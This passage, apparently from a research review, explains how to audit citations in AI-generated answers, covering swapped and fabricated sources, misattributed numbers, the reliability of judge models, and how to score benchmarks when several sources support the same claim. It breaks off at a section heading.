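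Checking that a source exists can't reveal that a real source is attached to the wrong claim. Jeong collected 4,863 citations from three models that answered biomedical questions with the help of ten databases. About 35 of them, or 0.7 percent, had an identifier that led nowhere. A judge model then compared 4,649 of the real ones with their claims and found that 15.9 percent did not support them. A second judge model put the share at 10.6 percent. Even by the lower figure, the models cited about 14 real sources that did not support the claim for every fabricated one.

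Searching the literature reduces the problem but does not remove it. Sun and Peng (2026), in *MagTrace*, asked Claude Sonnet 5 how the atoms' magnetic moments are arranged in 18 materials. When the model answered from memory, the abstracts of the real papers it cited contradicted its claims in 21 of 122 cases, or 17 percent. When it could search repeatedly and read papers, the share fell to 7 percent. These figures leave out papers that don't address the claim.

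Human reviewers catch only some of these errors. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 peer reviewers for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* and found that they checked citations selectively and gave the task low priority. The researchers also read the review guidelines of six leading computing conferences, none of which explained how to judge whether a citation supports its claim.

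### Three sources, two of them exchanged

Suppose an answer cites CIDRAP for the share of biomedical papers with an invented reference, Onweller and colleagues for the effect of extra searching on deep research models, and GPTZero's own report for the number of invented references it found at NeurIPS. Each source supports the claim it is cited for.

A second answer makes the same claims and lists the same sources but swaps the last two. A third answer uses three other sources. It cites Retraction Watch for the first claim. For the second, it cites *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* by Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), which repeats the figure from the original study. For the last, it cites Ansari, who analysed GPTZero's list.

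| Claim | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cites an invented work | CIDRAP | CIDRAP | Retraction Watch |
| Factual support falls by about 42 percent with 150 tool calls instead of 2 | Onweller and colleagues | GPTZero | Leung and colleagues |
| GPTZero found 100 invented references in NeurIPS 2025 papers | GPTZero | Onweller and colleagues | Ansari |
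| Supported pairs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Source overlap with the first answer | – | 1.0 | 0 |

An auditor who relied on source overlap would accept the second answer and reject the third, and both judgments would be wrong. Comparing claim–source pairs reveals the exchange but does not show which answer is right. The first two answers share one of five distinct pairs, an overlap of 0.2, while the first and third share none.

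The auditor therefore has to check each source against the claim it is cited for. Giving a judge model all three claims and all three sources at once would not work, because every claim has support in at least one of the sources. Swapped citations are easy to repair. When a source doesn't support its claim, the auditor can check the claim against the answer's other sources before looking elsewhere.

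### The support check, step by step

The auditor first isolates the claim and rewrites it so that it makes sense alone. For "It fell by half", the auditor would add what fell and when. Mistakes at this step affect every later step. In Jeong's audit, a software fault reduced about 11 percent of the claims to fragments of references, and the judge model marked them as unsupported because they contained no claim to support. Jeong had to extract and judge them again.

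The next step is to fetch the source, in full if possible. An abstract can be enough to show that the wrong paper was cited, but it won't reveal an error that only the full text contradicts. In Jeong's audit, 16.1 percent of 149 citations checked against the full text were unsupported, close to the rate from abstracts.

Then the auditor finds the passage that bears on the claim. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) automates this for long papers. The system picks the ten paragraphs closest in meaning to the citing sentence, narrows them to three, and checks the remaining text three sentences at a time. A small model estimates whether each group of sentences establishes the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the model is more than 90 percent confident that a group establishes or contradicts the claim, the check ends. Otherwise the system adds the sentences around the citation and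 tries again.

Cases that are still unclear go to a larger model, which judges each one several times. The system accepts the majority verdict if it has at least 60 percent of the votes. Otherwise, it returns "undecidable" and shows the passages to a person.

The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim. In one test case that Leung and colleagues built, the claim is that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms. The cited calculus textbook covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so it contradicts the claim.

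*Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a paper on medical answers, instructs a judge model to give each claim one of four verdicts: full support, partial support, no support or contradiction. The judge may use only the quoted passage as evidence, not its own knowledge. One contradicted point makes the whole claim contradicted, and if the judge is unsure between two verdicts, it chooses the one that gives the claim less credit. If a claim falls short, the judge also decides whether it overstates a point in the passage or adds a new one.

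A letter from 1980 shows how these verdicts differ. It stated that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. Fang and colleagues report that other papers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive, and that a 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20 percent of the citations mentioned that the finding was limited to hospital patients. The table applies the four verdicts to claims about what the letter found, using only the letter's statement as evidence.

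| Claim about what the letter found | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction was rare in hospital patients with no history of it | full | matches the statement |
| Addiction was rare in patients given narcotics | partial | overstates it by dropping both limits |
| Addiction was rare in such hospital patients, and those affected recovered | partial | adds a point about recovery |
| Long-term use at home is safe | none | the statement doesn't cover home use |
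| Addiction was common in such hospital patients | contradicted | the statement is the opposite |

Partial support needs its own label because the auditor can fix it by narrowing the overstated claim or finding another source for the added point, whereas a swapped source must be removed. The choice of label also greatly affects the results. In Jeong's audit, the first judge found full support for 37.4 percent of the real citations and partial support for 46.7 percent. Counting partial support as failure would raise the failure rate from 15.9 to 62.6 percent.

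Overstatement is common even in careful human writing. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) was written without a deadline by someone who had read the cited papers. When a program compared 15 claims in the first draft with their sources, one claim contradicted its source and four were too broad.

### Claims that rest on several sources

Some claims need two sources. Suppose an answer states that the share of biomedical papers with an invented reference rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026, and cites two pages. The first gives only the 2023 figure (1 in 2,828), and the second gives only the early 2026 figure (1 in 277). The two pages establish the claim only when combined, since the increase is 2,828/277, or about 10.2 times.

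Checking each claim-source pair separately would wrongly fail this claim. The checking instructions in *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) therefore allow for several sources jointly supporting a claim. It is practical to check each pair first and combine a claim's sources only if none of them fully supports it.

The auditor should also remove each source from the combination in turn and check whether the rest still support the claim. If they do, the removed source counts as support only if it supports the claim by itself. Without this step, the auditor could miss a swapped source cited alongside sound ones.

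### Sources behind paywalls

When a source is behind a paywall, the auditor can look for a free copy by the same authors, use a library, or fall back on the abstract. Li and colleagues propose another method for cases where none of these works. Their system collects open papers that cite the closed one and extracts what each says about it. It groups similar statements and gives each group a weight γ according to how prominent its papers and journals are, with the weights adding up to 1. Each group then votes on the claim: v is +1 if the group's statement supports it, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The result is

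V = v₁γ₁ + v₂γ₂ + … + vₖγₖ

A weighted total above 0.3 counts as support, a total below −0.3 counts as a miscitation, and anything else is undecidable. For example, if groups with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 vote +1, 0 and −1, the total is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is undecidable because it is not above 0.3. The system also gives no verdict if it finds fewer than six citing papers.

This method measures what other papers attribute to the source, which may differ from what the source contains. It would probably fail on the opioid letter, because most of the papers that cited the letter left out the limit to hospitals, so their votes would favour the overstated claim. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system can reproduce shared misconceptions. An auditor should treat the verdict as provisional and, if there is no verdict, record the support as unknown instead of absent.

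### Wrong papers and wrong identifiers

A swap is hardest to notice when the title, authors and identifier all match each other but belong to the wrong paper. Nothing looks odd, so the auditor can find the swap only by reading the paper. GPT-5 came close to this when it cited another paper on urinary tract cancer. Rao and Callison-Burch labelled some of the fields in that reference "substituted".

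Mismatched identifiers are easier to find. A wrong DOI is only a metadata error if the title and authors are correct. But if the citation is only an identifier, as in the vaccine example, it leads readers only to the wrong paper, so it counts as a swapped source.

A source with an invented title is fabricated even if its link works. One of the NeurIPS references that Ansari examined gives the title "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", but its identifier leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. Ansari counted a mismatched identifier as the main fault in 4 of the 100 references and as a secondary fault in another 29.

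A checker will miss all of these cases if it stops as soon as the identifier works. The procedure in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) has this weakness because it marks a citation as valid, with 100 percent similarity, once its DOI opens. In *CiteCheck* (2026), if an identifier leads to a paper whose title differs from the one in the citation, a second judge model compares the two and can override the first. Comparing titles takes far less time than reading papers, so it should come before the support check.

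### Real numbers from the wrong place

A number can also be genuine but describe something other than what the text claims. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues studied this in *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026), using papers that nine AI agents had written about 15 open research problems. The agents had run their own experiments, and the researchers had all the files, so they could trace each number in a paper to the result behind it.

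Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results, and 158 matched the results they were supposed to describe. The remaining 53 were unsupported, but 47 of those existed elsewhere in the agent's files and belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that such misattributed numbers made up 81 percent of all unsupported ones.

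Only six numbers were missing from the files, and these were not necessarily invented. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents may have calculated others without saving them.

| What the paper reported | What the number was |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The result of the method it was meant to beat |
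| An average error over three runs | The result of a single run, or a different kind of error |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 | A time of 1.57 seconds |

The obvious automatic check is to search the files for the number, but it accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files:

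score = shared words / (√all distinct words × √words in the paper's context)

If the paper's context has nine distinct words, the label has four, and three are in both, together they have ten distinct words and the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or about 0.32. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all ten.

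Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about 23 percent of the results in the papers set aside for testing, and most of the rest were traceable too. As with searches for missing references, failing to verify a number is not evidence that it was invented.

Given the same evidence as the human annotators, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The checker accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported numbers. In the part of the sample not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers accepted by both Claude and the checker were traceable, so their agreement is strong evidence that a number is traceable.

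The study covers one benchmark, and both annotators belonged to the research team, so the share of misattributed numbers could be quite different elsewhere. The same mistake can happen when an answer cites a published paper, for instance if the model copies a number from the wrong row of a table. An auditor who finds the answer's number in the source should still check what it measures, for which group and period, and in what unit.

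Systems that write papers can prevent some of these errors. In *ScientistOne* (2026), the writing model has to tag each claim with its evidence, such as a line in the experiment's log. A program then looks for the claim's number within three lines of the tagged location, and drops claims that have no source. This ties the number to one location, but the model could still tag the wrong experiment.

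### How reliable judge models are

Leung and colleagues tested eight judge models in July 2026 on a long report about 25 subjects, from beekeeping to black holes. They altered about 60 percent of its claims in 19 ways. One way, called source mismatch, replaced the link with a real page on the wrong topic. The report contained 624 claim–source pairs, and the sources supported 18.4 percent of them. Six judge models proposed the correct labels and a person reviewed them all, though two of the six were also among the eight being tested.

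The judges rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest alterations and nearly all of the most obvious ones. Leung and colleagues give no separate figure for source mismatches. Sources swapped within one answer may be harder to catch than these mismatches, because they are often about the same subject.

The judges' main fault was rejecting good citations. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18 percent of the supported pairs, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47 percent, and the other judges fell in between. The first two rows below give the error rates of these two judges, with the second row calculated from the published scores. The other rows show what those rates would mean in the benchmark and in a set of answers where 16 percent of pairs are unsupported, which is close to Jeong's higher estimate.

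| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported pairs rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Unsupported pairs accepted | 14% | 2% |
| Rejections that are right, in the benchmark | 95% | 90% |
| Rejections that are right, if 16% of pairs are unsupported | 47% | 28% |
| Support rate the judge would report, if the true rate is 84% | 71% | 45% |

In ordinary answers, then, most rejections by either judge could be wrong, and the measured support rates could be far too low. Onweller and colleagues found that cited pages backed only 39 to 77 percent of statements. The benchmark builds on their method, and if their judge was similarly strict, the true rates may be higher. But the two judges' error rates come from a single report full of deliberate mistakes, so they may not hold for ordinary answers.

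Li and colleagues report much better results on MisciteBench, a set of 6,350 false citations they created from papers in 254 fields. With the full text available, their system scored 98.8 percent using GPT-5 and 100 percent using Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 3 Pro. Across all 23 models, it scored 80 to 100 percent, compared with 55 to 97 percent when the same models were simply given the whole paper.

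With the strongest models, the paywall method scored 66 to 80 percent on the 3,810 simpler cases, compared with 22 to 36 percent when the same models used web search.

These scores can overstate how often a single try succeeds, because each model had three tries and needed only one correct verdict with a correct explanation. If the tries are independent, a score of 80 percent means a single try succeeds between 42 and 80 percent of the time. For a score of 98.8 percent, the lower limit is 77 percent. The test also contains only false citations, so it doesn't measure how often the system would reject sound ones, which was the main problem in the other benchmark.

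*GANDR* (2026) reports a test on legal answers that measured both kinds of error. Its tool flagged 87.5 percent of the claims that two law-trained annotators considered faulty, and 80.2 percent of its flags were right. These figures cover only the 131 claims on which the annotators agreed, presumably the clearer ones. The annotators also worked from the tool's list of claims, so the test could not reveal claims that the tool had failed to list.

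Agreement between judge models is only weak evidence that they are right. Jeong's two judges agreed fairly well on which papers were wrong, scoring 0.755 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a small check, people without medical training flagged fewer papers than the judges did, and their agreement with the judges was only 0.29 and 0.51. Judges can also be too lenient. Sun and Peng's judge was wrong on 8 of 31 hard cases, most often because it accepted a specific claim when the abstract was more general.

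An auditor can measure a judge's error rates on the answers at hand. The auditor first checks some pairs of claims and sources by hand and keeps those in which the source supports the claim. Exchanging sources among these pairs creates a set of known swaps, once the auditor has removed any pair in which the new source also happens to support the claim. The two error rates are the share of original pairs the judge rejects and the share of swapped pairs it accepts. Exchanging sources between claims on the same subject makes the test harder and more like the swaps that occur within a single answer.

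## Scoring when several sources support the same claim

Checking whether each cited source supports its claim takes work, so many benchmarks only check whether the model cited the gold source. They therefore count benign variation as an error when the model cites a different source that also establishes the claim.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often an answer also appears outside the gold source. They used 420 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and MMDocRAG, two benchmarks about long documents such as annual reports and research papers. One question asks for the highest share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The answer is 92 percent, and the gold source is a chart on page 7. The text of page 7 also gives the figure, as do a chart and a sentence on page 34. A model that cites page 34 gets no credit, although the answer is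 there. The study looked at places within a single document, but the same reasoning applies to separate works.

### Fact units and equivalent sets

Yuan and colleagues split each answer into *fact units*, the separate facts that one needs to derive it. A question about a ratio has two, the numerator and the denominator. For each unit, they looked for every place that establishes it alone. A *strict copy* gives the same value for the same thing, as "fully 92%" does for "92%". A *loose copy* supports the same conclusion with a different precision or scope, such as "about a third" for 33 percent. The equivalent set of a fact unit u contains its gold sources and its strict copies:

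E(u) = {gold sources for u} ∪ {strict copies of u}

Loose copies stay out of the set, and so do places that establish the fact only in combination.

In the main sample from MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5 percent of 154 questions had a strict copy outside the gold. In MMDocRAG, where a model chooses from 15 candidate passages and images, 28.1 percent of 196 questions had a candidate outside the gold that supplied a required fact by itself. Also counting loose copies raises these shares to 22.7 and 41.8 percent. Copies were most common in financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements. More than half of the questions about financial reports had a copy, compared with 1 in 24 for tutorial slides.

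Claude, an AI model, made all the annotations. Two people re-annotated 60 of the questions without seeing Claude's labels. Claude had found a strict copy in 30 of these, and the reviewers confirmed 28 and judged the other two to be loose copies. Both reviewers also found copies in 4 of the 30 questions where Claude had found none. After correcting for these errors, the estimated share of questions with copies is 30 to 33 percent for MMLongBench-Doc and 34 to 36 percent for MMDocRAG. The correction is imprecise because the estimate of missed copies comes from only 15 questions per benchmark, but the true rate is probably closer to one question in three than one in five.

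### Corrected precision and recall

Let C be the set of sources that an answer cites and G the set of gold sources. Single-gold scoring uses

precision = |C ∩ G| / |C|

recall = |C ∩ G| / |G|

The corrected versions use the equivalent sets:

precision = citations that belong to E(u) for a fact u they accompany / all citations

recall = facts u with at least one cited source in E(u) / all facts

These are the usual definitions of citation precision and recall, with the equivalent sets written out. If it takes two sources together to support a fact, the fact counts as covered when the answer cites both, and both citations count as correct.

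Suppose a claim has one gold source, g, and two equivalents, e₁ and e₂, while a fourth source, x, doesn't support it. The table also gives F1, a common way to combine precision and recall, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Sources cited | Single-gold precision | Single-gold recall | Single-gold F1 | Corrected precision | Corrected recall | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
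| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| g, e₁, e₂ | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e₁, x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single-gold scoring gives zero to an answer that cites only the sound source e₁, the same score it gives to an answer that cites only the unsound source x. It also halves the score of an answer that cites all three good sources.

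Recording more sources as gold doesn't fix this if the formula stays the same. If g, e₁ and e₂ are all gold, an answer that cites only e₁ has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/3, although one source is enough to support the claim. This is common in MMDocRAG, where gold passages repeat each other in 46 percent of the questions.

### How the correction changes rankings

Yuan and colleagues rescored the published outputs of 91 systems on their MMDocRAG questions. Their main correction, which is more cautious than the formula above, counts a gold passage as found if the cited passages cover every fact it supplies. Systems must still cite gold passages that state no required fact, such as table captions. The correction raised the average F1 from 0.533 to 0.601. Among the 65 systems that originally scored at least 0.5, 238 of the 2,080 pairs (11.4 percent) changed order.

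| System | Single-gold F1 | Rank | Corrected F1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with images | 0.736 | 1 | 0.790 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | 0.663 | 5 | 0.785 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with images | 0.646 | 9 | 0.697 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with images | 0.645 | 10 | 0.695 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 0.629 | 20 | 0.765 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.608 | 30 | 0.708 | 9 |

All six scores rose, so the systems that fell in rank gained less than those that overtook them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini cited about five passages per question, while the fine-tuned Qwen models cited two or fewer. The original scoring favours long lists of citations, since a system that cites every copy includes all the gold ones. Correcting only precision, by crediting valid citations outside the gold set, barely changed the ranking. Most of the change came from correcting recall, which stops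 penalising systems for citing one sufficient passage instead of several.

The 11.4 percent could be from about 8.5 to 15 percent with a different set of questions, and 41 percent of the reversed pairs originally scored within 0.01 of each other. The fine-tuned models had also trained on this benchmark's data, so their high ranks may not carry over to other tasks. Still, a developer who used the original scores to choose between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Qwen model would have picked the one that ranks 15 places lower on the corrected scores.

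### Two other checks

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, found a similar effect with whole documents. They trained models to cite documents from memory and scored each short answer against one gold document. They then used GPT-4.1 to check the citations of their best 7-billion-parameter model on questions about fictional documents. In 7 percent of the examples, the model cited a document that supported its answer but was not the gold one. In the main test, a model of this size and type cited the gold document for about 26 percent of these questions. If the checked model did about as well, crediting the extra 7 percent would raise its score by roughly a quarter.

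That may be slightly too generous, because GPT-4.1 checked whether the document supported the model's answer, which could be wrong. In another 6.2 percent of the examples, the model cited the right document but gave a wrong answer, so citing the gold source doesn't show the answer is correct either.

Choosing questions carefully helps less than one might hope. For *CiteME* (2024), experts chose 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with a single, clear citation for the model to recover. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on these excerpts, then had experts judge whether the other papers the models suggested provided evidence at least as strong as the cited paper's.

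| Model | Cited the recorded paper | Cited a paper the experts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 59.7% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 | 53.1% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.2% | 48.4% |

Kimi-K2 was more than 8 points behind DeepSeek-R1 under the original scoring but level with it when experts judged the suggestions. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 34 points to 23. The two columns are only roughly comparable, since the first averages five runs and the experts reviewed suggestions from one run.

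### Three ways to credit equivalent sources

A benchmark's creators can list equivalent citations in advance. For each question about a scientific paper, *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) lists the sections an answer must draw on and several acceptable passages from each. The score is the fraction of required sections from which the answer cites at least one acceptable passage, so covering two of three sections scores 0.67. This scoring is fast and gives the same result every time.

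It also marks down any good passage that is missing from the list. On a sample of 100 questions, about 81 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's citations quoted text that was in the paper, but only 57 percent matched a listed passage. Roughly a quarter of its citations were therefore real passages missing from the list, and the score can't show whether those passages were irrelevant or the list was incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the lists and also had the best coverage of the required sections, perhaps partly because it tends to pick the same passages when it lists them and when it cites them. For questions about the open web, where thousands of pages may be relevant, no list will be complete.

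A judge model can instead assess only whether each cited source supports the claim, as in the previous section. This works for sources that nobody thought to list, but the judge's errors affect the benchmark's scores. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on claims from the CiteME excerpts, paired with the papers that the human authors had cited. It accepted no more than 17 percent of these papers when it saw the abstract and 38 percent when it saw the full text. Newer judges do much better, but in some tests their main fault is still rejecting good sources.

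The third option is to accept any source that contains the answer string. This needs no judge and no list, but a string such as "41%" can appear in a document many times with different meanings. String matching also often misses sources that do support the claim. For 46 percent of the MMLongBench-Doc questions, the answer string did not occur on any page that Yuan and colleagues had identified as evidence, presumably because the answer was in a picture, was worded differently, or had to be calculated.

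They compared string matching and two small judge models with the human reviewers' verdicts on 30 MMDocRAG questions. The string matching used the numbers and quoted phrases in each fact.

| Method | Accepted sources that supported the fact | Supporting sources that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's annotations | 74% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judge | 78% | 58% |
| InternVL3-8B as judge | 65% | 87% |
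| String matching | 21% | 68% |

String matching is the worst of these, since four in five of the sources it accepted did not support the fact. Claude's annotations also had errors, but replacing them with the reviewers' verdicts on these questions only reduced the share of reversed pairs from 11.4 to about 10 percent.

The best approach is probably to start with a list, send unlisted sources to a judge model, have a person check some of the ones it accepts, and add those that pass to the list before rescoring every system. Sources that many systems cite are worth checking first. Among MMDocRAG passages outside the gold set, 30 percent of those cited by at least half of the systems were valid evidence, compared with 0.4 percent of those cited by fewer than a quarter. But 30 percent is far too low to accept a source just because many systems cite it.

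### Secondary reports and original sources

Two sources can both support a claim and still differ in quality. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, give the example of an answer that cites a science fiction film script for the concept of inertia. The script supports the statement, so the citation would get full marks if scored only on support, even if the search also returned a physics book.

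In one study, annotators were asked to improve the citations in 1,200 answers. They added a source to make the answer more credible in 6.7 percent of their decisions, about as often as they deleted a misleading citation (6.9 percent). An audit that checks only whether sources support the claims would therefore miss a fair number of changes that careful readers want.

A secondary report can also introduce mistakes, as Retraction Watch did when it misprinted the total number of fabricated references in the Lancet audit. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's deep research tools mostly relied on surveys and summaries of research papers instead of the papers themselves. For a number or a quotation, the original is usually the better source, unless a paywall keeps the reader from opening it.

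It seems best to record a source's quality separately from whether it supports the claim. If an auditor counted the film script as unsupportive, it would look the same as a swapped source, although the reader can confirm the statement in the script but not in the swapped source.

### Outdated sources

An old source may support a claim that is no longer true. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a security engineer who asks whether a flaw in the software library lodash is still unpatched. The announcement of the flaw matches the question closely, so the search finds it easily. The release note that records the fix uses different words and ranks 420th in a collection of 2,300 documents. The system answers that the flaw is unpatched, and the announcement seems to support this. The same problem occurs with drug approvals and later recalls.

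The auditor can avoid this by adding a date to the claim before checking support. The announcement can establish that the flaw was unpatched at the time of publication, but not that it is unpatched today.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judge models notice outdated sources, using 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. An answer citing the old standard was wrong if the question asked about a date after the replacement, and right if it asked about an earlier date. Judges caught nearly all the wrong answers when they had a correct record of which standards were still in force. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 old standards as still in force.

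| Judge | Caught from the two documents alone | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges followed the record over the documents they were given. With a warning that the record might be incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the problems it had missed, but false alarms also returned about standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced. Official registers of laws and standards are often out of date, so an auditor who gives one to a judge model should include the warning and check the extra flags by hand.

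### Several pages with one origin

Three news sites cited for the same claim may all have printed the same agency report, so a reader may mistake one source for three confirmations. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from the Chinese search assistant Tencent Yuanbao that had passed an automatic correctness check. In 33.2 percent of them, several of the cited pages traced back to the same origin. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* also found that the eight tools it tested cited syndicated and copied versions of articles.

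Copies are common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, compared 200,000 English news articles and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9 percent. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection and left out many of the matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs, 52 resulted from a shared agency report, 40 from a shared owner and 22 from syndication, while 27 were false matches. Their program recognised 92 percent of lightly edited copies, but none of the 200 articles that a language model had paraphrased.

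Judge models can treat copies of a single report as independent confirmation. When Metales and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 one report of each false claim about an invented person, it accepted 6 percent of the claims. When they gave it the same report from three outlets, it accepted 71 percent. For another small model, phi4, the share rose from 21 to 90 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was less sensitive to copies, and it accepted none of the false claims when a note explained that all the reports came from one source. The note had no effect on the smaller models.

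A faithful reprint supports a claim as well as the original does, so each copy belongs in the equivalent set. If the answer presents its sources as separate evidence, for instance by stating that several studies agree, their independence matters, and the auditor should count original sources instead of pages. CIDRAP and Retraction Watch, which both report the Lancet letter, would count as one source.

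### Support and actual use

A citation can be correct even if the model answered from memory or took the fact from a different document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that the text can be identical in all these cases, so the answer alone can't show where the model got the fact.

Experiments that change the input give partial evidence. In one test, Khan and Bhuyan pasted words from the model's answer into an unrelated passage, and the citation often moved to that passage. It almost never moved there when they left the words out (17 of 7,625 cases in a version that used passages from other questions), so the pasted words nearly always caused the move. Three models with extra training to search and answer correctly did no better than the model they were based on. But the test doesn't show that a model didn't use the passage it first cited, which may well have been the source of its answer.

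Another common test is to mask the cited passage and ask again. Yuan and colleagues show why, when the fact appears twice, an unchanged answer does not establish that the model didn't need the document. They gave four models six pages that included both the gold passage and a copy, and took the questions that each model answered correctly. The table gives the share of these answers that stayed correct.

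| Model | Gold passage masked | Every known copy masked too |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 20% |

Depending on the model, 41 to 56 percent of answers stayed the same when only the gold passage was masked but changed when every copy was masked. Those answers depended on the document, although masking one passage made them seem independent of it. Masking random text of the same area changed at most about 10 percent of answers. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 answers per model. InternVL3 and GPT-6.1 Sol also failed a validity check because too many of their answers stayed the same when masking should have removed the fact. In most of those cases, the fact was still visible or could be worked out from the rest of the pages.

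Masking one passage tests whether the model needs that passage, and masking every passage that states the same fact tests whether it needs the document to supply that fact. Neither test shows which passage the model originally used. If passages A and B both state the fact, the model can use either one when the other is masked, so the results are the same whether it originally used A, B or both. Giving A and B different false values would show which one the model follows when they conflict, but it might behave differently when they agree.

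*How Do LLMs Cite?* therefore uses activation patching, which replaces some of the model's internal signals with those from another run to see which ones affect the citation. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems don't have.

A checker that rejects citations based on masking can withhold correct answers that are correctly cited. One published method withholds an answer if masking the cited region doesn't change the answer. If Qwen2.5-VL always cited the gold passage, this rule would withhold 86 percent of its correct answers when the pages contained a copy of the passage, compared with 16 percent when they apparently did not.

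## Scoring answers that give no sources

Every check so far starts from a citation. An uncited answer has nothing to look up, and some of the usual formulas divide by zero. Benchmarks handle such answers in different ways, and the method can determine whether a cautious model ranks above or below one that invents references.

### Why the sources are missing

An auditor should first find out why an answer has no sources, because the reasons call for different scores.

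| Reason | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The extraction program missed them | The answer names a paper in running text, without a link | Extract again |
| No claim needs a source | A sum, or a restatement of the question | Leave out of the score |
| Nobody asked for sources | A chatbot defines a word without searching | Report separately |
| The model declined | The answer states that it can't give a reliable reference | Count as declined |
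| The model ignored a request | The prompt demands two references and the answer has none | Count as missing |

Extraction errors are easy to overlook. Naser found no citations in the 3,030 answers of the control described earlier, but used a stricter program on them than on the other answers. It counted a string only if it had at least two of three features: an author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or a volume with page numbers. A sentence beginning "Smith and Jones (2019) showed" has only the first, so it would not count. The models are very unlikely to have written full reference lists, but they may have mentioned some papers.

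Technical failures can also be mistaken for declined answers. In their test of 26 models, Topaz and colleagues left out 359 empty or fragmentary responses and counted 409 others as declined. Counting the 359 as declined too would have raised the declined share from 1.7 to 3.1 percent.

Deciding whether a claim needs a source is fairly easy, at least for people. For *CiteEval*, Xu and colleagues had annotators sort the statements in 1,200 answers by where their content came from, and the annotators agreed almost perfectly. Of the statements, 87.0 percent came from retrieved passages. Another 9.3 percent followed from earlier statements in the answer, such as a calculation that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories, and 0.6 percent repeated the user's question. The remaining 3.1 percent came from the model's own knowledge.

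Only the first group counts towards the *CiteEval* score. Leaving out the others is reasonable for sums and restatements but doubtful for the last group, which includes facts. In one case, the model gave the molecular formula of phenol when the retrieved passages mentioned only its molar mass. None of those passages could support the formula, so citing one would have been a mistake. But a reader has more reason to want a source for that formula than for anything the passages did contain. An auditor judging a whole product, including its search, should count such a claim as needing a source.

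In some products, whether an answer cites sources depends on whether the system searched the web. Schulte and colleagues found no citations in 57.8 percent of ChatGPT's runs, because it searches only for some questions and tends not to for definitions. Models that decline requests are rarer. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1 percent of the requests from Topaz and colleagues and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9 percent, while each of the other 24 models declined fewer than 3 percent.

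### What the scoring rules do with silence

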